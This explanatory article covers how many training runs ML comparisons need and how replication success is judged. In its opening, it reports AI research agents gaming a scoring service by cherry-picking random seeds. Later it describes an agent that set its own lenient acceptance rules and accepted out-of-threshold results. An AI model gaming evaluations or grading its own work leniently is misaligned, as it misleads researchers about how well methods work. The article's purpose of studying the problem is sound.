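In an earlier Anthropic project, agents could check their scores without limit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

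In a study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. One way the agents gamed the task was by repeatedly cherry-picking random seeds. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

The agents also used seeds legitimately. One of their best methods, which scored 0.93, trained the strong model with 16 seeds and combined the predictions after discarding the most extreme ones. This reduces the effect of any single lucky or unlucky seed.

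The 0.97 came from a test set that the agents could score themselves against, so results on other data are a better measure of the methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on coding. The researchers allowed some retuning for the new datasets, so these were not fully held-out tests either.

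In the hardest test, at production scale, Wen and colleagues applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, below another method's 0.93. The best of several configurations improved the model by 0.5 points on a held-out test, which was within the noise, and selecting the best may have inflated even that small gain. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method helps slightly or does nothing. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of eliciting the base model's own judgements, and they suspect that the method might work with a better one.

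## How many runs a small effect needs

The number of runs needed to compare two training recipes or two agents depends on how much the results vary from run to run and on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

### The usual rule

Call each side of the comparison an arm. Suppose each arm has n runs, the results within an arm have a standard deviation of σ, and the arms' true averages differ by Δ. The average of one arm has a standard error of σ/√n. The variances of the two averages add, so the difference between them has a standard error of

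SE = σ × √(2/n)

A test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance one time in twenty if the arms were equal. If the true difference Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would miss the threshold half the time, because it is as likely to land below Δ as above it. The experiment's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, would then be 50%.

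Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs in each arm:

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues apply this rule to their coding agents, whose scores typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 16 × (1.5/2)² = 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 16 × (1.5/1)² = 36. Halving the effect quadruples the runs, so a half-point difference would take 144. Raising the power to 95% increases the runs needed for a 2-point difference from 9 to 15. Noise matters as much as the size of the effect. For their least variable agent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, 8 runs are enough to detect a 1-point difference.

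### Three runs per arm

The rule assumes that σ is known. Usually researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, and a t-test accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate by raising the threshold. With three runs per arm, the difference has to exceed 2.78 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. The table shows the smallest effect, in run-to-run standard deviations, that an experiment detects 80% of the time.

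| Runs per arm | According to the rule | With a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rule is accurate enough for about ten or more runs, but with three it greatly overestimates the chance of detecting an effect. With three runs, a t-test would detect an effect of 2.3 standard deviations only about 55% of the time, and an effect of one standard deviation about 16% of the time.

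With three runs per arm, some tests can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 level. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a model with three seeds each, using an exact Mann–Whitney test, which looks only at how the results rank. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in only two of these does every run in one arm beat every run in the other. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the arms were equal, therefore can't go below 2/20, or 0.10. The paper reports exactly 0.10 on every measure and correctly notes that this is the lowest value possible. Four runs per arm would lower the minimum to 2/70, about 0.03.

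Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different spreads. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the results already collected, and a handful of results represents the full range poorly. When they split runs of a single algorithm into two groups of five, the bootstrap found a significant difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

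### Measuring the noise first

The rule requires a value for σ, and an estimate from three runs is very imprecise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trained models to reason in Greek, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three seeds, with a 95% interval for the true value of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Under the rule, detecting a 5-point difference takes 13 runs per arm if σ is 4.4 points, 4 if it is 2.3, and about 490 if it is 27.7.

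Small pilots also tend to underestimate the noise. Colas and colleagues simulated pilots of five runs and found that the estimates were 6% too low on average, and that errors of 40% were not unusual. In their example, a researcher whose estimate was 40% too low would choose 7 runs per arm when the experiment needed 17, and would then detect the effect only about half the time.

They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, suggests about 10. After a pilot of 10, the true standard deviation could be 1.8 times the estimate, so the experiment could need 3.3 times as many runs as calculated. After 20, the figures are 1.5 and 2.1. The extra pilot runs are worthwhile if the main experiment is expensive, but a pilot of 10 is far better than the usual three.

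Estimating noise by pooling many small experiments takes less compute than running a large pilot. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of ingredients, most of them with two seeds. Two seeds give almost no information about the noise of a single combination, but pooling these pairs with five runs of another combination gave a noise estimate with 19 degrees of freedom, about as much information as a pilot of 20 runs.

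This works only if the noise is similar everywhere. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how models count objects in images, ran each of 18 pairings of a model and a test condition three times. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 points, and the paper treats gaps of less than 1.93 points between two single runs as no difference. But the standard deviations of individual pairings ranged from 0.19 points, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one condition, to 2.47, for the open model Kimi K3 in another. The Kimi K3 figure accounts for about 70% of the pooled variance. Without it, the pooled standard deviation would be about 0.40, so 0.70 is too high for most pairings and far too low for the noisiest. The paper does warn readers never to judge Kimi K3 on a single run.

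### More responses do not replace more models

Collecting more answers from one trained model, such as the 720 responses per model in the emergent misalignment experiment, makes a claim about that model more certain, but not a claim about its training recipe. A claim about the recipe generalises only if the training run, which is the unit of replication, is repeated independently.

Suppose a researcher trains S models and collects m responses from each. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between models and σ_w the standard deviation between responses of the same model. The variance of the overall average is

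σ_b² / S + σ_w² / (S × m)

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. The standard error can never fall below σ_b/√S, however many responses the researcher collects.

Suppose a recipe produces models that give a bad answer 20% of the time on average, and the rate varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single response is either bad or not, so its standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 40 points.

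| Models | Responses per model | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Ten models with 100 responses each give a much better estimate than one model with 10,000. Treating those 10,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.4 points, about a twelfth of the real one. How to divide a budget between models and responses also depends on what each costs.

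Recent papers have begun to state their unit of replication. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses a training run from one seed and treats models saved at different points of a run as repeated measurements of that run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, notes that 200 test questions are not 200 independent seeds.

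*Phantom Gains* (2026) tested ways for a model to improve by training on its own output, each with three seeds and the same 175 problems. With a method based on majority voting, the model trained with the first seed learned to solve 20 problems it had failed and lost 11 it had solved. The other two learned 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24. The method helped with one seed and did harm with the other two. Since the problems were the same for all three, testing the first model on them more thoroughly would not have revealed this.

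A researcher can estimate σ_b by training several models and subtracting the variance caused by the limited number of responses from the variance in their scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports most of its results from one fine-tuned model per setting. It also repeated one setting five times with different samples of training documents, scoring each model on about 200 to 245 responses. The five rates were close together, and their spread includes response noise. For a rate near 50%, sampling about 220 responses would alone give a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so any variance beyond 3.4² would come from training. The paper notes that these five runs, which used one model and an earlier recipe, don't show how much other settings vary.

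### Designs that need fewer runs

When two models answer the same questions, taking the difference between their scores on each question removes the effect of difficulty they share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that this reduces the variance of the comparison by 2 × Cov/n, where Cov is the covariance of the two models' scores and n is the number of questions. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the comparison falls by the fraction ρ. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He gives the correlation as 0.5, but the variance he uses corresponds to a correlation of one third. At 0.5, the same formula gives 727 questions. His general point that an evaluation needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect differences of this size still holds.

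*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends paired tests, along with a power analysis before the experiment starts. For tasks that an agent passes or fails, it suggests McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one system passed and the other failed.

Miller also recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The standard error also has to account for related questions. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and in Miller's data the correct standard error was three times the one that treats every question as independent.

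Paired questions remove noise from the test and leave the noise from training. Shared seeds can reduce training noise, if the same seed has similar effects in both arms. With a correlation of ρ between the arms, the rule becomes

n ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)² × (1 − ρ)

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in a simulated economy where a learning algorithm sets taxes, with and without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, outcomes in the two versions had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. At 0.68, one paired run gives about as much precision as three unpaired ones. In one comparison, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when paired and −0.097 to 0.018 when unpaired. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax systems the simulated government settles on, with or without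 the basic income.

That explanation may not carry over to training neural networks, where two recipes tend to drift apart in a long run even when they share a seed, so their results may not be correlated. Sharing seeds does not reduce the variance of the difference if the correlation is zero, and increases it if the correlation is negative. Sharma writes that pairing does no harm at zero correlation, but with very few seeds it makes a real difference harder to detect. With three seeds per recipe, the difference has to exceed 4.30 standard errors in a paired test, compared with 2.78 in an unpaired one, so the correlation needs to be roughly 0.6 before pairing helps. The engineers' guide uses the standard deviation of the seed-by-seed differences measured in the pilot, which already reflects any correlation.

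Testing several changes in one experiment also saves runs. The study of model ingredients switched several on and off together, so every run contributed to the estimate for every ingredient. It ran two seeds for each of 16 combinations, 32 runs in total, and estimated each ingredient's effect by comparing the 16 runs with it to the 16 without it. The drawback is that some effects of combining ingredients can't be distinguished from the effect of a single ingredient.

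A better choice of average also helps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Researchers usually compared the median score across games from three to five runs, but the paper found that a reliable median took 50 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest, because it detects the same improvement with far fewer runs. It suits questions about typical performance, but it can hide occasional failed models, which is a problem if those failures matter.

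"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting an interval with every result instead of declaring it significant or not. An interval doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, but it shows which effects the experiment hasn't ruled out. The paper gets good bootstrap intervals from ten runs per game, fewer than Colas and colleagues allow, because it combines scores from 26 games, for 260 results in total. With three runs per game, the intervals were still too narrow.

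Sequential designs save runs by checking the results along the way and stopping when the answer is clear, but the checks have to be planned in advance. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between identical arms about 14% of the time. Requiring p < 0.016 at each check brings the rate back to 5%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, notes that the savings are smallest when two models are close, which is when runs are most needed. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), stopping points can also differ between repeats of the same evaluation, which makes the evaluation harder to reproduce.

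*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which the evaluator starts from a prior estimate, updates it after each result, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. It argues that the conclusion is valid whatever the reason for stopping, as long as the items come in random order and the model doesn't change during the evaluation. This is true of the updated estimate, but the evaluator's false alarm rate may still exceed 5%.

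Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. The answers to each question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question again can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature also changes the model being tested.

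### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

Low power does more than miss real effects. It also makes the effects that pass the test look too big.

Suppose two agents truly differ by 1 point, each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each agent is run three times. Even if the researcher knows σ, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/3) = 1.22 points, so the observed difference has to reach 2.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment has a power of about 13%. Any significant difference is at least 2.4 times the size of the true one, and those in the right direction average about 3 points. About one significant result in fifty has the wrong sign.

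*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* found the same effect by simulating 100,000 t-tests at each sample size. When the true difference was 1.0, the significant results averaged about 1.4 at a power of 0.46 and 1.8 at a power of 0.22. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (2026) explains that larger estimates are more likely to be significant, so the significant ones are not representative of all estimates.

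Noise can carry a small effect over the significance threshold, so a result that is significant despite a small sample need not reflect a strong effect. The opposite intuition is common, and *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls it a fallacy. A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* found in brain imaging. In the example above, requiring p < 0.01 would raise the smallest significant difference from 2.4 points to about 3.2. Strict thresholds reduce false positives, but only more runs reduce both false positives and exaggeration.

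For a rerun planned around a published difference of 3 points, the rule suggests 16 × (1.5/3)² = 4 runs per arm. If the true difference is 1 point, four runs have a power of only about 15%, so the rerun will probably fail to detect the real effect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka give the same warning about the gaps in their own study, which they picked out after seeing the data. They recommend basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

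### When one run is enough

Some researchers argue that a large effect needs no statistics, which is true if the noise is already known from other runs, the effect is many times larger than the noise, and the comparison was not the most striking of many. For a 10-point difference and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the rule gives about a third of a run, and the table in Bjarnason and colleagues' paper lists one run per arm. One run per arm gives no standard deviation, so the noise estimate has to come from other runs.

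*DecoyCount* meets the first two. It measured the noise before comparing any models and found a 22-point gap in GPT-6 Astra's results. Even at the noise level of the least stable model, that gap is about six times the typical difference between two single runs. Comparing with a fixed number also takes fewer runs, because only one side varies. The rule is then 8 × (σ/Δ)² runs, which comes to little more than one for the flight-delay agents' improvement on their starting program.

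Whether a set of runs is large enough depends on the claim. In the Greek experiment, accuracy varied so much across three seeds that a difference of several points would be weak evidence of a real effect. But all three models did all of their reasoning in Greek, so the runs are good evidence that the training changed the language they reason in.

A gap can look large only because σ is a poor summary of the results. When some training runs fail, as with BERT-large on small datasets, a 20-point difference between two single runs may mean only that one of them failed. A few runs can also miss a rare outcome. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, an outcome that appeared in none of eight runs could still have a true rate as high as 37%.

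## What counts as a successful replication

Whether a replication succeeded can depend on the criterion. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. It found that 36% of the repeats gave a significant result, 47% of the original effects lay inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval, and 68% of the effects were significant when the team combined the original result with the repeat. Statisticians have no established standard for choosing between such criteria, according to Held's *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018).

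An invented example shows how the criteria differ. A team trains models with a new recipe and with a baseline, using three seeds for each, and reports that the new recipe scores 4.0 points higher. A second team repeats the comparison with new seeds and finds a gap of 1.5 points. Both teams know from earlier experiments that scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, so each measured gap has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3) = 1.63 points. The original gap is 2.45 standard errors from zero (p = 0.014), and the rerun's is 0.92 (p = 0.36).

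### Getting the same number

Identical output is the strictest criterion. It suits an exact repeat, but a rerun with new seeds can never meet it.

A looser criterion counts a rerun as successful if its result falls within a fixed tolerance of the original. With a tolerance of 10%, the second team needed a gap between 3.6 and 4.4 points, so its gap of 1.5 fails. Even if the true gap were exactly 4.0 points, a comparison this noisy would land in that range only 19% of the time.

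A tolerance works only if it is wider than the noise, and a percentage of the reported number doesn't depend on the noise. For example, if a recipe scores 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a 5% tolerance allows 4 points either side, and one rerun falls that close to a single original run about 84% of the time. If the paper reports the same result as a 20% error rate, the tolerance allows only 1 point, and the chance drops to about 28%.

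### Reaching the same conclusion

The weakest criterion is that the rerun's gap has the same direction as the original. The rerun passes because its gap is above zero, but half of all reruns would pass even if the recipe made no difference. Agreement in direction becomes informative when several reruns share it, since five reruns of a recipe with no effect would all favour it only about 3% of the time.

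Under the "significant again" criterion, a replication succeeds if it finds a significant result in the same direction. Harms's *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) calls this vote counting. The second team needed a gap of at least 3.2 points (1.96 standard errors) and fell short. But the criterion does not measure how close the two results are. They differ by 2.5 points, and that difference has a standard error of 1.63 × √2 = 2.31 points, so they are compatible even though only one is significant.

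A true finding can easily fail this test. Suppose the original gap were 3.2 points, just significant, and the true gap were also 3.2. Reruns of the same size would scatter evenly around 3.2, so only half would be significant. Goodman pointed this out in *A Comment on Replication, P-Values and Evidence* (1992). If the true gap equals the original 4.0, the chance of a significant rerun is 69%.

In practice, the chance is usually lower, because a barely significant estimate tends to exceed the true effect. If true effects in a field are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation equal to one standard error of a typical study, the true effect behind a just-significant estimate averages half that estimate. A rerun of the same size would then be significant again about 21% of the time.

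In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated the distribution of true effects in experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science. They found that a result with p = 0.05 has a 10% to 25% chance, depending on the field, of being significant again when the study is rerun at the same sample size. In experimental economics, the chance was 40% at p = 0.01 and reached 80% only for p-values below 0.00006. Their estimates predicted the outcomes of real replication projects more accurately than prediction markets did. Machine learning may have a different mix of large and small effects, so its replication rates could be higher or lower.

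Their work also shows that a failed rerun of this kind proves little. For an economics finding with p = 0.05, a successful replication cut the probability that the true effect was close to zero from 16% to 2%. A failed one raised it only to 21%, because a failure is likely even when the effect is real.

A significance criterion becomes too lenient with enough runs. With 400 seeds per recipe, a true gap of 0.4 points would usually be statistically significant, so the rerun would count as a success even though the gap is a tenth of the published one.

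### Landing inside an interval

The original result's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the rerun falls inside it. Even if the finding is true, we should expect fewer than 95% of reruns to do so, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the original result and each rerun has uncertainty of its own.

If two experiments measure the same true effect with the same standard error, SE, the rerun lands inside the original 95% interval about 83% of the time. The difference between their results has a standard deviation of √2 × SE. The rerun lands inside the interval when that difference is smaller than 1.96 × SE, which is 1.96/√2 = 1.39 of its standard deviations, and a bell curve has 83% of its area within 1.39 standard deviations of the centre. Cumming and Maillardet gave this result in *Confidence Intervals and Replication* (2006). About one in six good reruns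 therefore misses, and a smaller rerun misses more often. With one seed per recipe instead of three, the second team would have landed inside only 67% of the time.

A 95% prediction interval corrects for this by using the standard deviation of the difference. Here the interval is 4.0 ± 1.96 × 2.31, or −0.5 to 8.5 points, and the rerun passes again. Patil, Peng and Leek recommended this approach in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016).

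The drawback is that a noisy original result is very hard to contradict. This interval includes zero, so a rerun that showed no gap would still count as a successful replication.

Both intervals also assume that the two experiments measure exactly the same effect. That may not hold when teams use different library versions or their own code, since the true effect can differ slightly between setups. With several reruns, a researcher can estimate this extra variation and include it in the prediction interval. For this reason, *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) recommends comparing a new result with a set of earlier ones.

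### Showing that an effect is missing

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. An equivalence test tries to show that any difference is negligible. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and tests whether the true difference lies within it. The usual version, which Schuirmann set out in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), succeeds when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

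To show that their results agree to within 2 points, the two teams need the 90% interval for the difference to fit between −2 and 2. The interval runs from −1.3 to 6.3, so the test can't show agreement. The test would have failed even if the second team had also measured 4.0, because the interval extends 3.8 points on either side of the difference. The second team can't solve this by running more seeds, because the original's standard error of 1.63 would still make the interval extend at least 2.7 points on either side.

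An equivalence test is more useful on the rerun alone, where it can show that the true gap is too small to matter. With a margin of 1 point and no real gap, the second team would need about 69 seeds per recipe for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

Simonsohn's *Small Telescopes* (2015) proposes a less demanding test. If an astronomer reports a planet seen through a small telescope, and a much larger telescope finds nothing there, the planet may still exist, but the small telescope could not have shown it. The test therefore checks whether the rerun rules out every effect large enough for the original experiment to have plausibly detected. Simonsohn sets the threshold at the effect size that the original had a 33% chance of detecting.

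1. A test has 33% power when the true effect is 1.52 standard errors from zero, which is 2.5 points here.
2. The rerun counts as a failed replication if its gap is significantly below 2.5 points, in a one-sided test at the 5% level.
3. That requires a result 1.645 standard errors lower, or below −0.2 points.

The second team's 1.5 is far above −0.2, so it doesn't show that the gap was too small for the first team to have detected. It isn't significantly above zero either, so the test is inconclusive. Simonsohn recommends 2.5 times as many samples as the original, and eight seeds per recipe would give an 80% chance of a clear failure if there were no real gap. Harms notes that the 33% benchmark is arbitrary, but the rerun would also be inconclusive with a benchmark of 50%.

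### Weighing the two results together

*Bayesian Tests to Quantify the Result of a Replication Attempt* (Verhagen and Wagenmakers, 2014) proposes the replication Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the rerun's results. One is that there is no effect, and the other is that the effect is about the size the original experiment found, allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate.

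If there is no gap, the rerun's result follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1.63 and a height of 0.160 at 1.5. If the original is a good guide, the curve is centred on 4.0, with a standard deviation of 2.31 and a height of 0.096 at 1.5. The Bayes factor is 0.096 / 0.160 = 0.60, so the rerun favours "no gap" by about 1.7 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would now put the probability of no gap at about 62%. This small shift reflects how little three seeds can add. The method considers only those two possibilities, and a real gap of 1.5 points fits neither very well.

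Pooling treats the two experiments as one larger experiment. They are the same size, so the pooled gap is the average of 4.0 and 1.5, or 2.75 points. Its standard error is 1.63/√2 = 1.15, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 5.0. The pooled data still support the original finding, but with a smaller gap.

Held objects that pooling takes both results at face value. If the first team published because its result was significant, 4.0 is probably too high, which makes the average too high as well, though by less. A strong original result can also outweigh a rerun that points the other way. If the first team had found a gap of 7.0 points, a rerun that found −2.0 would still leave a significant pooled gap of 2.5.

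Held's own measure, the sceptical p-value, is much stricter. It is based on a hypothetical sceptic who believes the effect is near zero, just strongly enough that the original result fails to persuade them. The replication succeeds only if the rerun conflicts with that belief. With an original gap of 4.0 points and the usual significance level, a rerun of the same size would have to show a gap of at least 5.3 points. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) develops the measure with a separate threshold, but still requires each study to be convincing enough on its own. This guards well against flukes, but it also rejects many real effects that researchers first measured in small experiments.

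The table lists the criteria that give a clear pass or fail in the example. The last two columns show how often a rerun of the same size would pass, given the original result of 4.0, if the true gap were 4.0 and if it were zero.

| Criterion | Gap the rerun needed | Rerun of 1.5 | Passes if true gap is 4.0 | Passes if true gap is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 3.6 to 4.4 | Fails | 19% | 1% |
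| Same direction | Above 0 | Passes | 99% | 50% |
| Significant again | At least 3.2 | Fails | 69% | 2.5% |
| Inside original 95% interval | 0.8 to 7.2 | Passes | 95% | 31% |
| Inside 95% prediction interval | −0.5 to 8.5 | Passes | 99% | 63% |
| Significant when pooled | At least 0.5 | Passes | 98% | 37% |

The criteria that rarely reject a true finding often accept a false one, and three seeds are too few to avoid both errors. Hedges and Schauer state the general problem in the title of their 2019 paper, *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*.

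### How tests of AI agents judge success

Researchers who test whether AI agents can reproduce papers mostly use simple criteria. RECLAIM (Salunkhe et al., September 2026), a test on 100 machine learning papers, fixed one target for each paper before any agent started. For 62 papers, the target is a single number, and the agent's result has to fall within the tolerance the paper states, or within 5% if it states none. For 21 papers, the method has to beat a baseline by any margin, so 41% against 40% passes. For another 14, the result has to meet a set threshold.

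The default 5% rule is simple, and an agent can't loosen it afterwards, but its tolerance doesn't depend on how much the original result varies. For a target accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33, it allows 4.7 points either side. If 0.33 is the standard deviation over five seeds, a prediction interval for one new run would allow about 1 point. For a target optimality gap of 3.25%, the rule allows only 0.16 points. The "any margin" rule is too lenient, because a method no better than its baseline would win about half the time.

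Of the 400 attempts, 76 ran the right experiment faithfully but missed the target, slightly more than the 73 that succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of the 76 misses came from agent errors and how many from seeds or hardware, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines. If chance caused all 76, the agents' success rate without it would have been 37% instead of 18%. These misses were most common when the agent had to train the model itself (37 of 132 attempts, against 24 of 136 with released weights). Training adds both seed variance and opportunities for mistakes, so either could explain the difference.

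Running more seeds would have helped separate the two. The instructions told agents that a target reported as a mean and standard deviation "deserves the missing seeds" if they had computing time left, and on average the agents used less than a fifth of their allowance. In the grading, a single run without a fixed seed that lands inside the tolerance scores 9 out of 10, and a result with fixed or averaged seeds can score 10. Both count as reproduced, and the graders' notes on seed variance never change a miss into a success.

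In social science, a replication can be judged by a different criterion, whether its estimates are close to the original ones. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a written description of the methods from 48 papers, but not the original code or results. They checked whether each regression coefficient, an estimate of how strongly one thing is related to another, had the same sign as the original and whether it was within 1.96 of the original's standard errors. The best agent matched the sign for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients met the standard-error test.

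This test checks whether the new estimate falls inside the original confidence interval, which doesn't suit reruns on the same data. The standard error describes how much the estimate would change with a new sample of people. The agents analysed the same sample, so a correct reproduction should match the published number apart from rounding. If the standard error is large, an agent can choose the wrong analysis and still pass. For example, if the published coefficient is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, an agent that got 0.19 would pass despite being 90% off.

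Kohler and colleagues also give letter grades by percentage deviation, from A for under 2% to E for 60% or more, and that 0.19 would get an E. Because the grades use percentages, a small absolute error in a coefficient near zero can get a poor grade.

Most of these original results have no seed variance, since ordinary regression code gives the same answer every time, so the variation comes from the agents. Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 papers three times each. The grades for whole tables were mostly stable, but in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between an agent's own runs, the results differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the paper. It can also come from a gap in the paper's description. In one case, the data recorded Democrats as 200, but this wasn't in the paper, and an agent that assumed 100 got the wrong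 answer.

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), the agent listed a paper's claims and chose its own acceptance rule for each before judging its output. It also had to link every result to a recorded run. It attempted four papers three times each, and all 158 claims it listed counted as matched.

The agent's perfect score means little because the agent set the rules, so Hans and Bilionis also checked the results that had a comparable number against thresholds based mainly on the papers' own accuracy. Of these 39 results, 37 were within the thresholds. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and 16.4% against a threshold of 10%, but the agent had accepted both. The agent's judgement also varied between attempts. For one paper, it listed 8 claims on two attempts and 25 on the third. Depending on the paper, it chose the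 same type of rule every time for 46% to 95% of the claims.

Hans and Bilionis's fixed thresholds can accept a result that is consistent with a paper's claim but falls outside a percentage tolerance around the published number. In one task, a neural network had to recover a known coefficient, and three attempts missed the true value by 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. None of these closely matches the published error, but all are below the 10% threshold, and the paper's claim was that the method recovers the coefficient accurately. Hans and Bilionis argue that exact equality is the wrong standard here because papers often leave out the seeds and sampled training data that fixed the original result.

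None of these three studies measures how much the original's results vary across seeds. RECLAIM ignores this variation when judging a replication, Kohler's team uses a standard error that measures something else, and Hans and Bilionis avoid needing it by comparing errors with a limit.

### Replicable learning algorithms

Theoretical computer scientists have approached the problem from the other side, by designing algorithms whose results will replicate. In *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell gave a formal definition, and later papers call the property replicability. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

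Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Two teams draw independent datasets, S₁ and S₂, from the same source and run the algorithm with the same string of random numbers, r. Their outputs must be identical with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the allowed chance of failure.

Exact repeats and reruns with new seeds both keep the data. Impagliazzo and colleagues change the data and keep the random numbers.

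Sharing randomness helps because it lets both teams round their answers in the same way. In the example, the teams could treat their own training runs as the data and share only the position of a rounding grid:

1. Both teams use the shared random numbers to place a grid with cells 10 points wide at a random offset.
2. Each team measures its gap, here 4.0 and 1.5.
3. Each reports the centre of the cell that contains its result.

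The two results are 2.5 points apart and the grid cells are 10 points wide, so a cell boundary falls between the results 25% of the time. Otherwise, the teams report the same number. If each team placed its own grid, the cell centres would almost never match.

Rounding produces this agreement but reduces accuracy, since it can move a result by up to 5 points. Three-seed comparisons would need cells about 18 points wide to agree 90% of the time, which is too coarse to be useful for a gap of 4 points. To agree that often with cells 2 points wide, each team would need about 255 seeds per recipe. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many runs, just as halving a standard error does.

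The definition leaves out several things that matter when checking a paper. It doesn't require the output to be correct, so an algorithm that always answers "4 points" is perfectly replicable, and researchers have to prove accuracy separately. It also allows the output to change with r, so it doesn't limit seed variance. It doesn't cover a change of data source, such as a new benchmark, or a second team's coding mistakes.

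Ordinary neural network training does not meet the definition if the output is the full set of weights, because training on different data with the same seed produces different weights. The definition is therefore a goal for designing algorithms, and the two teams in the example can't use it to judge whether the rerun succeeded.

### Matching the criterion to the claim

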